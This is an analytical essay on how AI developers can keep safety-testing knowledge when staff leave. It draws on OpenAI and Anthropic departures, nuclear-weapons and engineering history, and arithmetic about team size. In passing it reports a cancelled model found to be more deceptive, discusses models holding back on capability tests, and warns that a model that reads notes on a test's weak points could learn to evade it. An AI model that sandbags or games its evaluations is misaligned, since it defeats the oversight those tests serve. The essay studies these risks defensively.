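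These objections apply to different decisions, because a company can seat its testers among the people who train models and still have them report to someone outside research, with a separate budget. OpenAI's reorganisation changed both the working relationship and the reporting line. Chen's argument is a good reason for the closer working relationship, but it does not explain why the head of research should also be the testers' boss. OpenAI does have a check outside this reporting line, a board committee on safety and security chaired by an outside academic, Zico Kolter. How often the committee overrules the company's managers is not public.

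Other technology companies had earlier broken up similar teams or dismissed their leaders, although those teams mostly dealt with fairness and related harms. Google kept its Ethical AI team after the departure of its co-leader Timnit Gebru in 2020, but dismissed the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, early in 2021. In 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles, but kept the central office that wrote the rules. Later that year Meta instead broke up its central Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to groups building AI products.

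Microsoft lost people who put its rules into practice, though the rules themselves stayed in place. Meta kept many of its people but no longer had the team that coordinated them. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what happened to the two companies' products afterwards, which would be very useful.

### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who listed their jobs in an open letter. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped to lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Balesni was negotiating with other companies to preserve "monitorability", the ability to detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it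 works.

OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the three discussed in their letter, and denies that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the alleged offence included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

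The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they believed they were acting within their roles, and that the rules for the investigation were still changing while they worked on it. They deny leaking information to the press. They also say that Wang opened a sensitive email by accident because the company had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

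The public evidence does not show who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi is very critical of the company but accepts that it could have legal or ethical reasons for not saying more. OpenAI may know of a serious offence that it cannot describe, or it may have used vague rules to remove people who had become inconvenient.

The damage to organisational memory does not depend much on the answer. Korbak reports that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Brundage had time to tell colleagues where each part of the work was going, but someone who leaves like this does not. The files remain, but METR's staff had to find a new contact, and Balesni's successor had to win the trust of people at rival companies. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, argued that outside evaluators can do their job only if both they and the company's executives trust researchers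 inside the company.

The dismissals could also discourage the staff who remain. The letter warns that colleagues may now be afraid to speak or to work with outsiders, and asks OpenAI to explain what the rules allow. OpenAI replied that it encourages debate and was completing contracts with outside assessors. The researchers' fear is plausible, but it is a prediction from people with a grievance. A count of the concerns staff raised before and after October would be much better evidence, if OpenAI kept one and let outsiders see it.

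### Resignations in public

David Robinson left OpenAI in the same week or so. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson blamed the company's culture. Robinson thinks OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then improving the safeguards makes repeated failures inevitable, and that AI developers should work more like nuclear power plants, with slower planning and several layers of protection.

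OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* also reports that the company was expanding its work with outside evaluators.

OpenAI probably lost knowledge that is hard to replace when Robinson left. Someone who has overseen 12 safety reports knows more than the results chosen for publication, including which tests gave confusing results, which claims provoked arguments and which sentences lawyers wanted to soften. Robinson has not described any such loss, so this is an inference from Robinson's role.

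A resignation at Anthropic shows why publicity is a poor guide to what a company has lost. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's Safeguards Research team, warned in a resignation letter that the world was in peril. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that Sharma wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions but gave no specific reason for leaving. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Sharma planned to study poetry. Outsiders could learn little from the letter about what would happen to the team's work.

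Jacob Coxon's resignation that September got far more attention. His post saying that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade drew more than 125 million views. But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on safety. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to win might lead to.

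Coxon's post was clearly important as a warning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. Coxon's departure was probably a much smaller loss of organisational memory than Sharma's or Robinson's.

Company leaders have offered other explanations for the departures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the departures of summer 2026 mainly to strategy, and one of its sources called them an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. That comment covered sales and operations executives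 as well as safety staff, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. Still, a company can be better off after losing an experienced leader, and a list of departures doesn't show when that has happened.

### Has OpenAI forgotten anything?

The best evidence of a memory problem at OpenAI comes from a former employee who wrote to Obsolete in 2025. Even while working there, this person "could never really tell what we had promised", whether the company had done it or who was responsible. This failure of transactive memory would make departures more harmful, because colleagues who do not know who is responsible for a promise may not notice when that person leaves.

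Some of OpenAI's conduct that spring would fit this description. The company had promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety test results for its most advanced models. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing a safety report that described the tool as a frontier model. It then released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

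But none of this proves that anyone forgot, because people who remember a rule can still choose to drop it, as at NASA before the Columbia accident. OpenAI gave a reason for its decision on GPT-4.1. Deep Research may have come out early because of a deadline. The promise to test specially trained models disappeared from a document that staff had spent months revising, so somebody probably decided to remove it.

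Firm evidence of forgetting would be more like the Columbia investigation's account of Boeing's Houston engineers. The investigators could name the lost skill, the people who had it and the decision that was worse without it. They had the power to demand documents and interview everyone involved. No AI developer seems to have published a similar account of its own work. Such losses may be rare, or nobody may have looked for them.

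### A release that OpenAI cancelled

There is at least one good sign that a safety function survived its leader's departure. When Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in November 2024, Johannes Heidecke took over. Heidecke announced his departure in July 2026, and Jain became interim head. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that the company was looking for a permanent replacement, although by August OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety.

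On September 28, less than three months after Heidecke's announcement, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Voice of Sikkim reports Jain as saying that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat*, citing the Guardian, adds that the company had suspended training of its most advanced models. Unlike the GPT-4o tests, the tests of Astra found a serious problem, and the company acted on it.

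Having a post for a head of safety systems probably helped continuity. Superalignment ended within days of losing its leaders, but the safety systems post was filled after each departure. Both successors came from inside OpenAI. Heidecke had worked there since 2021 and Jain had already led safety teams there, so neither had to learn the tests from written records. The Preparedness team had no head for more than ten months, and its next one came from another company.

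One cancelled release is still limited evidence. Jain had been in charge for less than three months, and most of the people who had designed the tests may still have been there. OpenAI's agents had also attacked another company only two months earlier, so a second embarrassment would have been very damaging. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI cancelled a release in 2029, after several years without a serious incident, because of a test whose designer had left long before.

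## What can be handed on to a successor, in writing, in person or through AI systems?

A safety expert who leaves can hand on facts and reasons in writing, but only if somebody later finds and reads them. Judgement is harder to pass on, and a successor usually has to work beside the expert to acquire it. Several papers from 2026 suggest that AI systems could keep much of what people never write down. None of them tested the idea on a human team that had lost a member.

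### What weapons designers could not write down

Nuclear weapons are a good test of what documents can preserve, because the governments that own them have strong reasons to keep the knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue from the history of how the weapons spread and from designers' recollections that documents would not be enough to preserve it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy "by impersonal means", such as a computer file. Tacit knowledge cannot be copied this way, or at least not completely.

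The physicists who built the first atomic bombs underestimated how much of the work was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi, summarising their research in The Independent, recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously. Britain and the Soviet Union later had detailed information about the American design, but both took longer than the Americans to build their first bomb. Smaller budgets and a shortage of uranium could explain much of that delay, so the comparison only suggests that tacit knowledge mattered.

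MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, become "uninvented" if design work stopped and the last designers retired without teaching anyone. A later team would have to reinvent part of the technology instead of copying it. Similarly, an AI developer that lost everyone who ran a testing programme could have to reinvent part of their work, even if it kept every file.

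### The Fogbank problem

The United States had to reinvent part of its own technology when it tried to remake Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that it decided in 2000 to start again, to extend the life of the warheads. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes an official audit which found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

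NNSA knew about this gap in advance. The audit, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), describes a sensible plan. NNSA would build a new plant early enough to sort out any problems, practise the process in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, partly because the manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction schedule. NNSA did not use the pilot plant as planned, and it left the substitute until late. The first refurbished warhead was a year behind schedule, and the agency spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems.

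In March 2007 the engineers thought they had a working process for making Fogbank, but the material had problems in its final tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. That September NNSA made Fogbank one of its top priorities, and by 2008 it could make the material again.

A 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal explained what had gone wrong. The new plant cleaned one of the raw materials more thoroughly than the old plant had, which removed an impurity that turned out to be essential. Engineers discovered this by comparing the new material with old production records, and then put the missing chemical back.

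The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a perfect handover would not have saved the project. Their old measurements did help, though the people who took them could not have guessed why they would be useful. This is a good reason for a testing team to keep its raw results as well as its conclusions.

I think poor planning, as well as lost knowledge, caused the problems with Fogbank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy group in Washington, argues that the audit attributes the problems to poor planning at least as much as to missing staff. In an August 2009 reply that the Center reprinted, NNSA denied that it had lost the knowledge but accepted that departures had complicated the work. I think the two causes are connected, because missing knowledge made the problem hard and poor planning left too little time to solve it. If engineers had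 used the pilot plant properly, they might have noticed the trouble with the impurity years earlier.

The audit also recommended that NNSA's future schedules leave time for unexpected technical problems. Although this recommendation was public and addressed to a named official, GAO eventually closed it as not implemented and noted that the problem persisted.

### Why stored lessons go unread

Most lessons never reach a public report. For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers who write flight software at a national space research centre. Their department supports about 15 space missions, so the researchers expected it to be good at learning from failure. All ten said the department had no formal process for doing so, and all had seen the same kinds of failure more than once.

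Six of the ten described losing knowledge when colleagues left. One joined a team whose senior engineer then left, so she was alone with no experience. Another asked how anyone could train a team whose members change every six months.

Eight of the ten said that writing down a lesson was up to the individual. Those who wrote lessons down put them wherever seemed convenient, such as a bug tracker, meeting notes, a wiki or a scientific paper. Most knew little about the wiki. One engineer said that you usually cannot find a page unless somebody sends you the link. The most senior engineer described two questionnaires meant to stop failures from recurring, but none of the others mentioned them.

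Instead, everyone asked the senior engineer, which worked well enough while the engineer was there. A project manager once rang in tears because a satellite would not start, and the engineer recognised the fault at once because somebody had fixed it three months earlier. The manager had no way of knowing that a solution existed. If the engineer had been on holiday or had retired, the team would presumably have had to solve the problem again.

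The study is small, and two of the ten interviewees were among its authors. But five interviews at other organisations, in fields such as defence and healthcare, produced much the same complaints.

An organisation can have a proper database of lessons and still fail to pass them on. NASA has had one since the 1990s, but the General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the agency's managers did not routinely collect or share lessons. Ten years later, NASA's inspector general found that managers rarely consulted the database or added to it, although the agency's rules required it.

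One reason is that people search only when they suspect there is something to find. The colleague who wants to raise the biology test's threshold sees an ordinary number and has no reason to look into its history. An engineer at the space centre complained that "there's no process to bring lessons down to you".

Lessons also tend to be too narrow or too broad. Engineers at the centre often recorded how they had fixed one fault in one project, which did not help a colleague with a slightly different fault. The organisation's software guidelines were too broad, because they filled 150 to 200 pages and nobody could remember all the rules.

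Finally, writing a lesson down takes its author time and usually benefits somebody else, perhaps years later. Project funding at the centre paid for the work itself, but ran out before the time came to reflect on it.

In one of the exceptions, a fault kept coming back, so a team wrote a short guideline on what to do and what to avoid. New members followed it, and the fault did not return. The guideline seems to have worked because it was part of the job instructions, so nobody had to look for it.

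### Reasons, overlap and rehearsal

Trevor Kletz, who collected cases of chemical companies repeating their own accidents, recommended that every instruction, code and standard include a note explaining why it exists, with an account of the accidents it would have prevented. He also advised companies never to remove equipment or abandon a procedure without knowing why it was introduced. The other remedies in *Lessons from Disaster* include discussing old accidents as well as recent ones in safety bulletins, teaching them to students and new staff, and checking periodically that people still follow the recommendations from past investigations.

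Writing the reason for a rule beside the rule takes very little effort and mostly solves the problem of finding it later, because anyone who wants to change the rule has to open the document that contains both. Software teams do a version of this with architectural decision records, which are short notes of what they decided and why. *Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering* (Chua and Ajila, 2026) recommends making these records compulsory.

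Kletz's advice rests on long experience and a large collection of accidents, not on a comparison of companies that did and did not follow it. The Navy's reactor programme, which records the reason for every technical requirement, is an encouraging example, but it also does many other things well, so its success may not be due to this practice.

A written explanation cannot teach someone to notice that a result looks odd. The best way to teach this is probably for the expert and the successor to do the job together for a while. The successor first watches, then does the work while the expert watches and interrupts only when something is about to go wrong. Finally, the successor works alone but can still ask questions. The interruptions are the most useful part because they show the expert what they knew but had not thought to mention.

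There is little evidence on how long an overlap should last. The Spanish lecturers in Sune and Fernandez's study needed at least three semesters to become expert, which suggests that a fortnight's notice is far too short for difficult work. Some people leave without notice, as Korbak did at OpenAI. A developer therefore has to arrange the overlap while the expert still intends to stay, for example by having two people run each important test.

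Rehearsal and storytelling can help pass on knowledge of rare events. American coal mining was at risk of losing such knowledge. *Knowledge management and transfer for mine emergency response* (Vaught, Mallett and colleagues, 2006) reports that the industry's workforce fell from about 221,000 in 1977 to about 75,000. Mines hired few young workers over that period, so most of the people who had handled a serious emergency were nearing retirement at the same time.

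The researchers asked 30 veterans of mine rescues to describe particular incidents and the decisions they had made, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. One remembered entering a mine after a methane release and finding two miners alive under a sheet of clear plastic. The older miner had cut a compressed-air hose and used it to fill the space under the sheet with breathable air. They survived because the mine's manager had decided to leave the compressed air on, in case somebody underground was breathing it. Without this story, a rule against shutting off the compressed air would be much easier to ignore.

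Vaught and colleagues then used the accounts to build a computer simulation. The trainee plays the superintendent of a small mine and spends the first part of the day on payroll and holiday requests. Around mid-morning a worker calls to report a smell of smoke. From then on the trainee decides what to do and sees the consequences. Afterwards an instructor goes through a log of every decision. The trainees in one session in July 2000 said they enjoyed it and learned from it, but nobody measured whether they would handle a real fire better.

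One of the veterans said the scenarios should be based on real incidents. His team had begun with hypothetical emergencies, which did not prove much because anyone could argue about the details. When they used real incidents, the trainees had to accept what had happened. If a ventilation door had burned in the fire, they had to manage without it.

### Handing on a dangerous-capability test

The biology test from the opening example shows how these methods fit together. The table lists what a successor would find in the files and what the author might take with them when they leave.

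| Part of the test | What the files contain | What only the author may know |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The questions, the prompts and the grader's rules | The grader rejects many correct answers for their format; several other prompts gave worse results |
| Report | Each model's score and the date of the test | Which scores looked suspicious, which questions the biologists argued about, and how hard the team tried to get better answers |
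| Threshold | The number 40 and what happens above it | A score of 40 means about 60 correct answers |
| No file | Nothing | How a model behaves when it seems to be holding back, and which biologist to call about a strange answer |

The author could write down most of the right-hand column in an afternoon. The file that records the threshold should also include the reason for it and what would justify changing it. If a successor repaired the grader so that it no longer rejected correct answers, a model with 60 correct answers would score 60 instead of 40, and the old threshold would be much too strict. Someone who knew the reason for the threshold could safely raise it to 60. Without the reason, the company might keep the old threshold, or conclude from the jump in scores that its models had become more dangerous.

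Some changes will affect the test in ways even its author did not expect, as the cleaner ingredients did with Fogbank. A simple precaution is to keep an old model with a known score and retest it after every change to the code. If it scored 31 last year and scores 38 today, the test has changed, since the model is the same.

Recognising that a model is holding back takes practice. The author and the successor could read the same 50 conversations, mark the suspicious ones separately and then compare their marks, so that the author can explain the cases where they disagree. They could also rehearse a meeting at which somebody proposes raising the threshold. The successor would practise defending the existing threshold aloud, which is a different skill from knowing the reason for it.

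### How an AI system could keep the rest

Experts rarely find a free afternoon to write down what they know. AI assistants might help because experts already use them while working. A researcher who asks an assistant to debug a grader, and then discusses with it whether the threshold should be 40 or 50, has explained the problem without meaning to document anything.

*Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes how colleagues could use such traces. Each employee's assistant keeps a private memory of decisions and the reasons for them. Two employees agree on which subjects to share. Their software then exchanges the names of those subjects, along with alternative names generated by a language model, because different teams often use different words for the same thing. One employee can then ask a question without interrupting the other. Their assistant sends it to the other's assistant, which searches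 its memory and returns what it finds with the owner's name attached.

If this worked well, it could solve the search problem, because an assistant could check for relevant history every time somebody edited a threshold, whether or not that person suspected there was any.

Sundaresan built a prototype that passed all nine of its tests. In one, it was asked about a "compound registry" and found the right answer in a memory filed under "drug-discovery". But the tests all ran on one computer, with invented data for three fictional employees. Sundaresan says they show that the design works as specified, and leaves measuring any benefit to a real workplace for later.

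In this design, an assistant can record only what comes up in conversation with it. Sundaresan thinks this might include things that people could explain but usually don't, such as the reason for a decision, though not physical skills or knowledge that belongs to a group as a whole. Each memory also stays on its owner's own system, where colleagues can reach it only while that system is online, so they would presumably lose access to it when the owner leaves the company.

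A central archive would survive an employee's departure. Sundaresan worries that people will share less if their employer can see everything, but the evidence the paper reviews is mixed. In one study of military officers, close monitoring reduced knowledge sharing. In another study, employees shared more when the purpose of the monitoring was to help them develop. A reasonable compromise would be for safety staff to review their assistant's notes every month or so and release the useful ones to a company archive, rather than waiting until somebody resigns.

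Better evidence about inherited rules comes from teams made up entirely of AI agents. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had such teams write and repair software over long periods. When the agents kept running into the same problem, they could propose a rule, and if the team adopted it, the rule became part of the system that managed their work. One rule required a reviewer to check any change to a shared part of the program against the written specification, and to see up-to-date test results, before anyone approved the change. The system enforced this rule 211 times in a single run.

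The researchers then gave the rules to new agents that had no memory of the earlier work and were building a different product. They compared three conditions, with 30 runs in each.

| What the new agents inherited | Share of test cases passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| The rules as text | 34.6% |
| The same text, with the rules also built into the workflow | 41.2% |

Building the rules into the workflow added about 6.5 percentage points compared with text alone. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7 to 15.6 points, so the benefit could be quite small. The results for text alone and for no rules also varied a lot between runs, and their ranges overlap considerably.

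The result fits what the space-centre engineers said about instructions that nobody enforced, although AI agents differ from people, and getting software to pass its tests is a different goal from making a release safe. A developer could build the biology test's history into its release software in the same way, so that nobody can change the threshold without responding to the recorded reason. People under pressure might respond with an empty phrase, but they would have seen the reason, and the company would have a record of who ignored it.

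Chua and Ajila suggest that AI assistants could draft decision records from discussions and write emergency instructions from the logs of past incidents. Their paper also includes a simulation in which good knowledge practices raise a software project's "knowledge capital" by 63.8% over ten years. The simulation gives very little evidence about AI assistants, because the four practices whose settings they list do not include AI, and they chose parameters that seemed plausible instead of estimating them from real projects. They also report that the practices virtually eliminate the risk of a knowledge crisis, but that risk was only 0.64% in the simulation to begin with.

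### False entries that look right

The most obvious danger is that an AI system will record something false. Chua and Ajila warn that a language model's mistakes are harder to spot than a person's because they sound plausible, and that a false entry in the archive may mislead people for years.

Suppose that the author of the biology test never discussed the threshold with an assistant. After the author leaves, a colleague searches the archive for the reason the threshold is 40. The system finds emails about caution and answers that the team chose a conservative figure because it was uncertain. That answer is wrong, and it supports the argument for raising the threshold. If the archive had returned nothing, the colleague might have called the author.

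Chua and Ajila recommend that a person review every AI-written entry, and that the archive label these entries so later readers know to be careful. For safety tests, it would also help if the system returned the original words, with their author and date, before any summary of its own. Chua and Ajila also suggest using language models to work out lost reasons from old code and tests, which could be very useful if everyone treats the results as guesses to check.

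An archive can also mislead successors by what it leaves out. *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) simulated companies run by AI through nine periods between 1990 and 2040, with each company writing lessons for its successors. Three companies stored lessons about markets and customers, and each changed its business at all eight transitions. The fourth stored only lessons about how to test an idea. It changed its business three times and never built a product. We can't tell how much the stored lessons mattered, because there were only four runs and the fourth also had a separate, very strict critic. But a safety archive containing only procedures could plausibly produce successors who do little except follow procedures.

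### Who will learn by doing the work?

If an AI assistant can answer a newcomer's questions, the company may decide to hire fewer newcomers or give them less of an expert's time. There are signs of this at Anthropic, where the share of junior technical hires has fallen and some employees get fewer chances for mentoring.

According to *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), chip designers have usually picked up part of what their colleagues know by reviewing designs and fixing faults together. If AI systems take over that shared work, whatever nobody recorded is likely to be lost completely when an engineer leaves, in a field where mistakes are expensive. The paper also argues that people cannot judge an AI system's decision well if they have never struggled with such a decision themselves. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) similarly argues that managers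 in software companies take the AI's output as proof that the company still has the skill, so they hire fewer apprentices and notice the loss only when something unusual breaks.

Both papers are based on experience and other people's research, and neither measured the loss. Rohde relies partly on a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and today's systems are far more capable than the ones tested. Better models don't remove the problem, though, because they still have no access to reasons that nobody recorded.

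Chua and Ajila's model offers a simple way to think about the trade-off. Leaving out sudden losses, it assumes that the stock of written knowledge, S, changes at the rate

dS/dt = βH − γS

Here H is the expertise of the staff, β is how quickly they turn it into records, and γ is how quickly the records go out of date. Over time S, the quantity of useful records, settles at βH/γ. An assistant that doubled β would double S if expertise stayed the same. If the company also let expertise fall by half, it would end up with as many useful records as before but half the expertise to interpret them. The equation is an assumption, but a fair one, since somebody has to understand a test to explain it.

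The practical answer is to let newcomers do some of the work the slow way. Chua and Ajila suggest setting aside hours in which engineers work on important systems without AI. A new tester could mark a sample of the biology answers by hand whenever a new model arrives. This would take a day or two and would probably reveal the grader's problem with formats, even if every record of that problem were lost.

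### Asking a model about the tests for models

Safety staff also face a problem that most professions do not, because the AI system that stores the reasons for a test may be the model that the test is meant to evaluate, or a closely related one.

Even an honest model may share the blind spots of the model under test. Ghosh's simulation had a version of this problem, because in every run the same model played the company and scored its decisions. The scores rose over time, but this may partly reflect the model remembering history rather than learning, since the judge's ratings also suggested that later decisions relied more on knowledge of what had really happened. Lee and colleagues raise a similar objection to letting AI write both a chip design and its tests, because engineers have long kept those two jobs apart.

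A model that was trying to pass the test would be a worse problem. The archive would contain the test's weak points, such as which prompts work badly and what makes a tester suspicious. These notes would help a successor, but they would also show the model what to avoid if it could read them or had learned from them in training.

A developer can reduce these risks without giving up the archive by keeping it out of training data, blocking the models under test from reading it, and searching it with an older model that staff already know well. Release thresholds are also few enough that the reasons for them can stay in ordinary documents. Before each release, the people who sign it could explain those reasons to one another without asking a model.

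## How many people does a safety function need to survive departures?

A developer needs enough people with each skill that, after an ordinary run of departures, at least one is left to teach the next, because judgement can be passed on only by someone who has it. Simple arithmetic suggests that having a second person greatly reduces the risk of losing a skill. A third helps much less if all three work in the same team, because whatever makes two of them leave will often make the third leave too. The records of open-source software projects roughly fit this pattern, but hospital programmes show that safety work can also lapse while people who could do it still work there.

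### The arithmetic for a small team

Suppose training somebody to run the biology test takes a year, and each person who can run it has a probability p of leaving within that year. If n people have the skill and leave independently, the chance that all of them leave before a successor is ready is p^n. If p is 20%, this chance is 20% for one person, 4% for two and 0.8% for three.

Colleagues often leave for the same reason, though. They may fall out with management together, or the company may dissolve their team, as OpenAI has done several times. Let c be the chance of a shared shock like this, after which everybody with the skill leaves. The chance of losing the skill is then

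c + (1 − c)p^n

The first term covers years with a shock, and the second covers years without one in which everybody happens to leave. The table uses 5% for c.

| People with the skill | Chance of losing it, independent departures only | Chance of losing it, with a 5% chance of a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |

These inputs are illustrative, since no AI developer has published the figures needed to estimate them, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Adding people can shrink the second term almost to zero, but the total cannot fall below c.

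Adding a third person reduces the risk much more if they work outside the team, where the shock would not affect them. Suppose two testers work together and a third works in another department under a different manager. If the chance of losing both teammates is 8.8% and the chance of losing the outsider is 20%, the chance of losing all three is about 1.8%, less than a third of the risk with three testers in one team. The outsider would need to run the test a few times a year to stay in practice.

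Most teams also have several skills to protect. If five tests each have their own pair of specialists, the chance of losing at least one test within the year is about 18%, even without a shared shock. If three people could each run all five tests, the chance would fall to 0.8%, although the team would lose every test at once if all three left. Few people can master five difficult tests, but some cross-training is probably a better use of money than hiring a third specialist for each test.

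Faster training also lowers the risk. If good records and regular practice cut the training time to six months, each person's chance of leaving within that time falls to about 10.6%, and the chance that both members of a pair leave falls to 1.1%. A year contains two such periods, so the yearly risk is about 2.2% instead of 4%. The risk from a shared shock stays the same.

### What happens to open-source projects

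Open-source software is a good place to check this reasoning, because anyone can see who changed which file and when. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) studied 133 popular projects on GitHub. They scored each developer's knowledge of a file by whether the developer had created it, how often they had changed it and how often other people had. Developers with a high enough score counted as authors of the file. A program then removed the developer who was an author of the most files, and repeated this until fewer than half of the files had an author left. The truck factor was the number of developers removed.

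The truck factor was one in 34% of the projects and two in another 31%. Linux had the highest, at 57.

Such counts are easy to inflate. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included thousands of short installation recipes from volunteers, and two without them. People who appear in the records under several names can also inflate the count. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects and defines the factor more simply, as the smallest number of people responsible for half of the changes. Merging duplicate identities reduced the number of projects with a factor of two or more from 18.7 million to 6.7 million.

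AI adds another source of error to truck factor estimates, because people may submit code that they did not write and do not fully understand. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-written code affects estimates of who a project's experts are, which are used to calculate the truck factor. A safety team could likewise overestimate how many people understand the biology test if it counts everyone who has ever run it, especially if an AI agent did most of the work.

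A project with a truck factor of one may survive the loss of its one key person. Avelino, Passos and colleagues asked developers whether losing the people the study had identified as key would cause trouble. Developers from 30 projects agreed at least partly, while those from 27 disagreed, usually because they thought others could take over. A developer of IPython, whose main authors were salaried, expected the project to hire replacements.

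*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects. In 315 of them, or 16%, every main developer stopped contributing for at least a year. About two-thirds of those 315 had a truck factor of one, meaning they depended on one person, compared with 55% of the whole sample. So roughly one in five of the projects that depended on one person lost that person, while roughly one in eight of the others lost all their main developers.

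If people left independently, a one-in-five risk for one developer would mean a risk of at most one in 25 for two or more. The actual figure was about three times as high. If the larger projects had all depended on exactly two people, the model would match both figures with a 9% chance that a given developer leaves alone and a 12% chance of a shared shock, which makes the shared risk larger than the individual one.

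That 12% is not a forecast for an AI developer. Some of the projects may have been finished or obsolete, giving everyone the same good reason to stop. A project's main developers could also leave years apart and still count as a joint loss, whereas the model covers departures within one training period.

Gradual departures are also a risk. PointCloudLibrary, a large project for processing 3D images, had six main developers, who all joined in 2011. Five had stopped contributing before May 2014, and the last stopped in June 2015. The website of the non-profit that supported the project became inactive in 2014. Six developers were not enough protection because nobody replaced the first ones to leave. A safety team should start training a replacement when it goes from three experts to two, not when it has only one.

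Of the 315 projects, 128 recovered by attracting new main developers. In just over half of these, all the new main developers had contributed before the loss, so occasional contributors are a useful reserve. But *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, many of them less popular, and found much worse odds. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new one. In both studies, most projects that recovered did so with just one new main developer, which presumably left many of them nearly as fragile as before.

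### What the survivors lose

In the model, a skill is safe if at least one person still has it. Studies of sudden deaths suggest that this is too optimistic, because the people who remain also do less good work. Economists study sudden deaths rather than resignations because such deaths strike good and bad teams alike, while people tend to resign from teams that are already in trouble and would have done worse anyway.

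Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly at 67 or younger. They matched the scientists' co-authors with similar researchers who had not lost a collaborator, and compared what the two groups published. Across 5,267 pairs of scientist and co-author, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

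Collaborators who worked on similar topics to the dead scientist lost significantly more than the others, but those who had worked with the scientist recently or often did not. The economists conclude that collaborators mainly lost a source of ideas. Si and Wang (2026) also find that high-quality output fell only for collaborators whose knowledge was close to the dead scientist's. This is a problem for anyone who relies on redundancy, because a colleague with the same expertise is the best person to keep a test running but may also be the one whose own work suffers most.

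Working together does seem to matter for ordinary inventors. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used US tax and patent records to follow 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less than a matched group, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. Disruption at the employer did not explain the decline. Most of it came from the loss of inventions the pair would have made together, and it was larger when they had collaborated more.

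The value of a partnership also seemed to grow with each joint project rather than depend on a lucky match at the start. So two testers who take turns running a test may both have the skill, but they will not build the same working relationship as two who run it together. If one member of an established pair leaves, a developer can hire a skilled replacement, but the new pair will need time to build that relationship.

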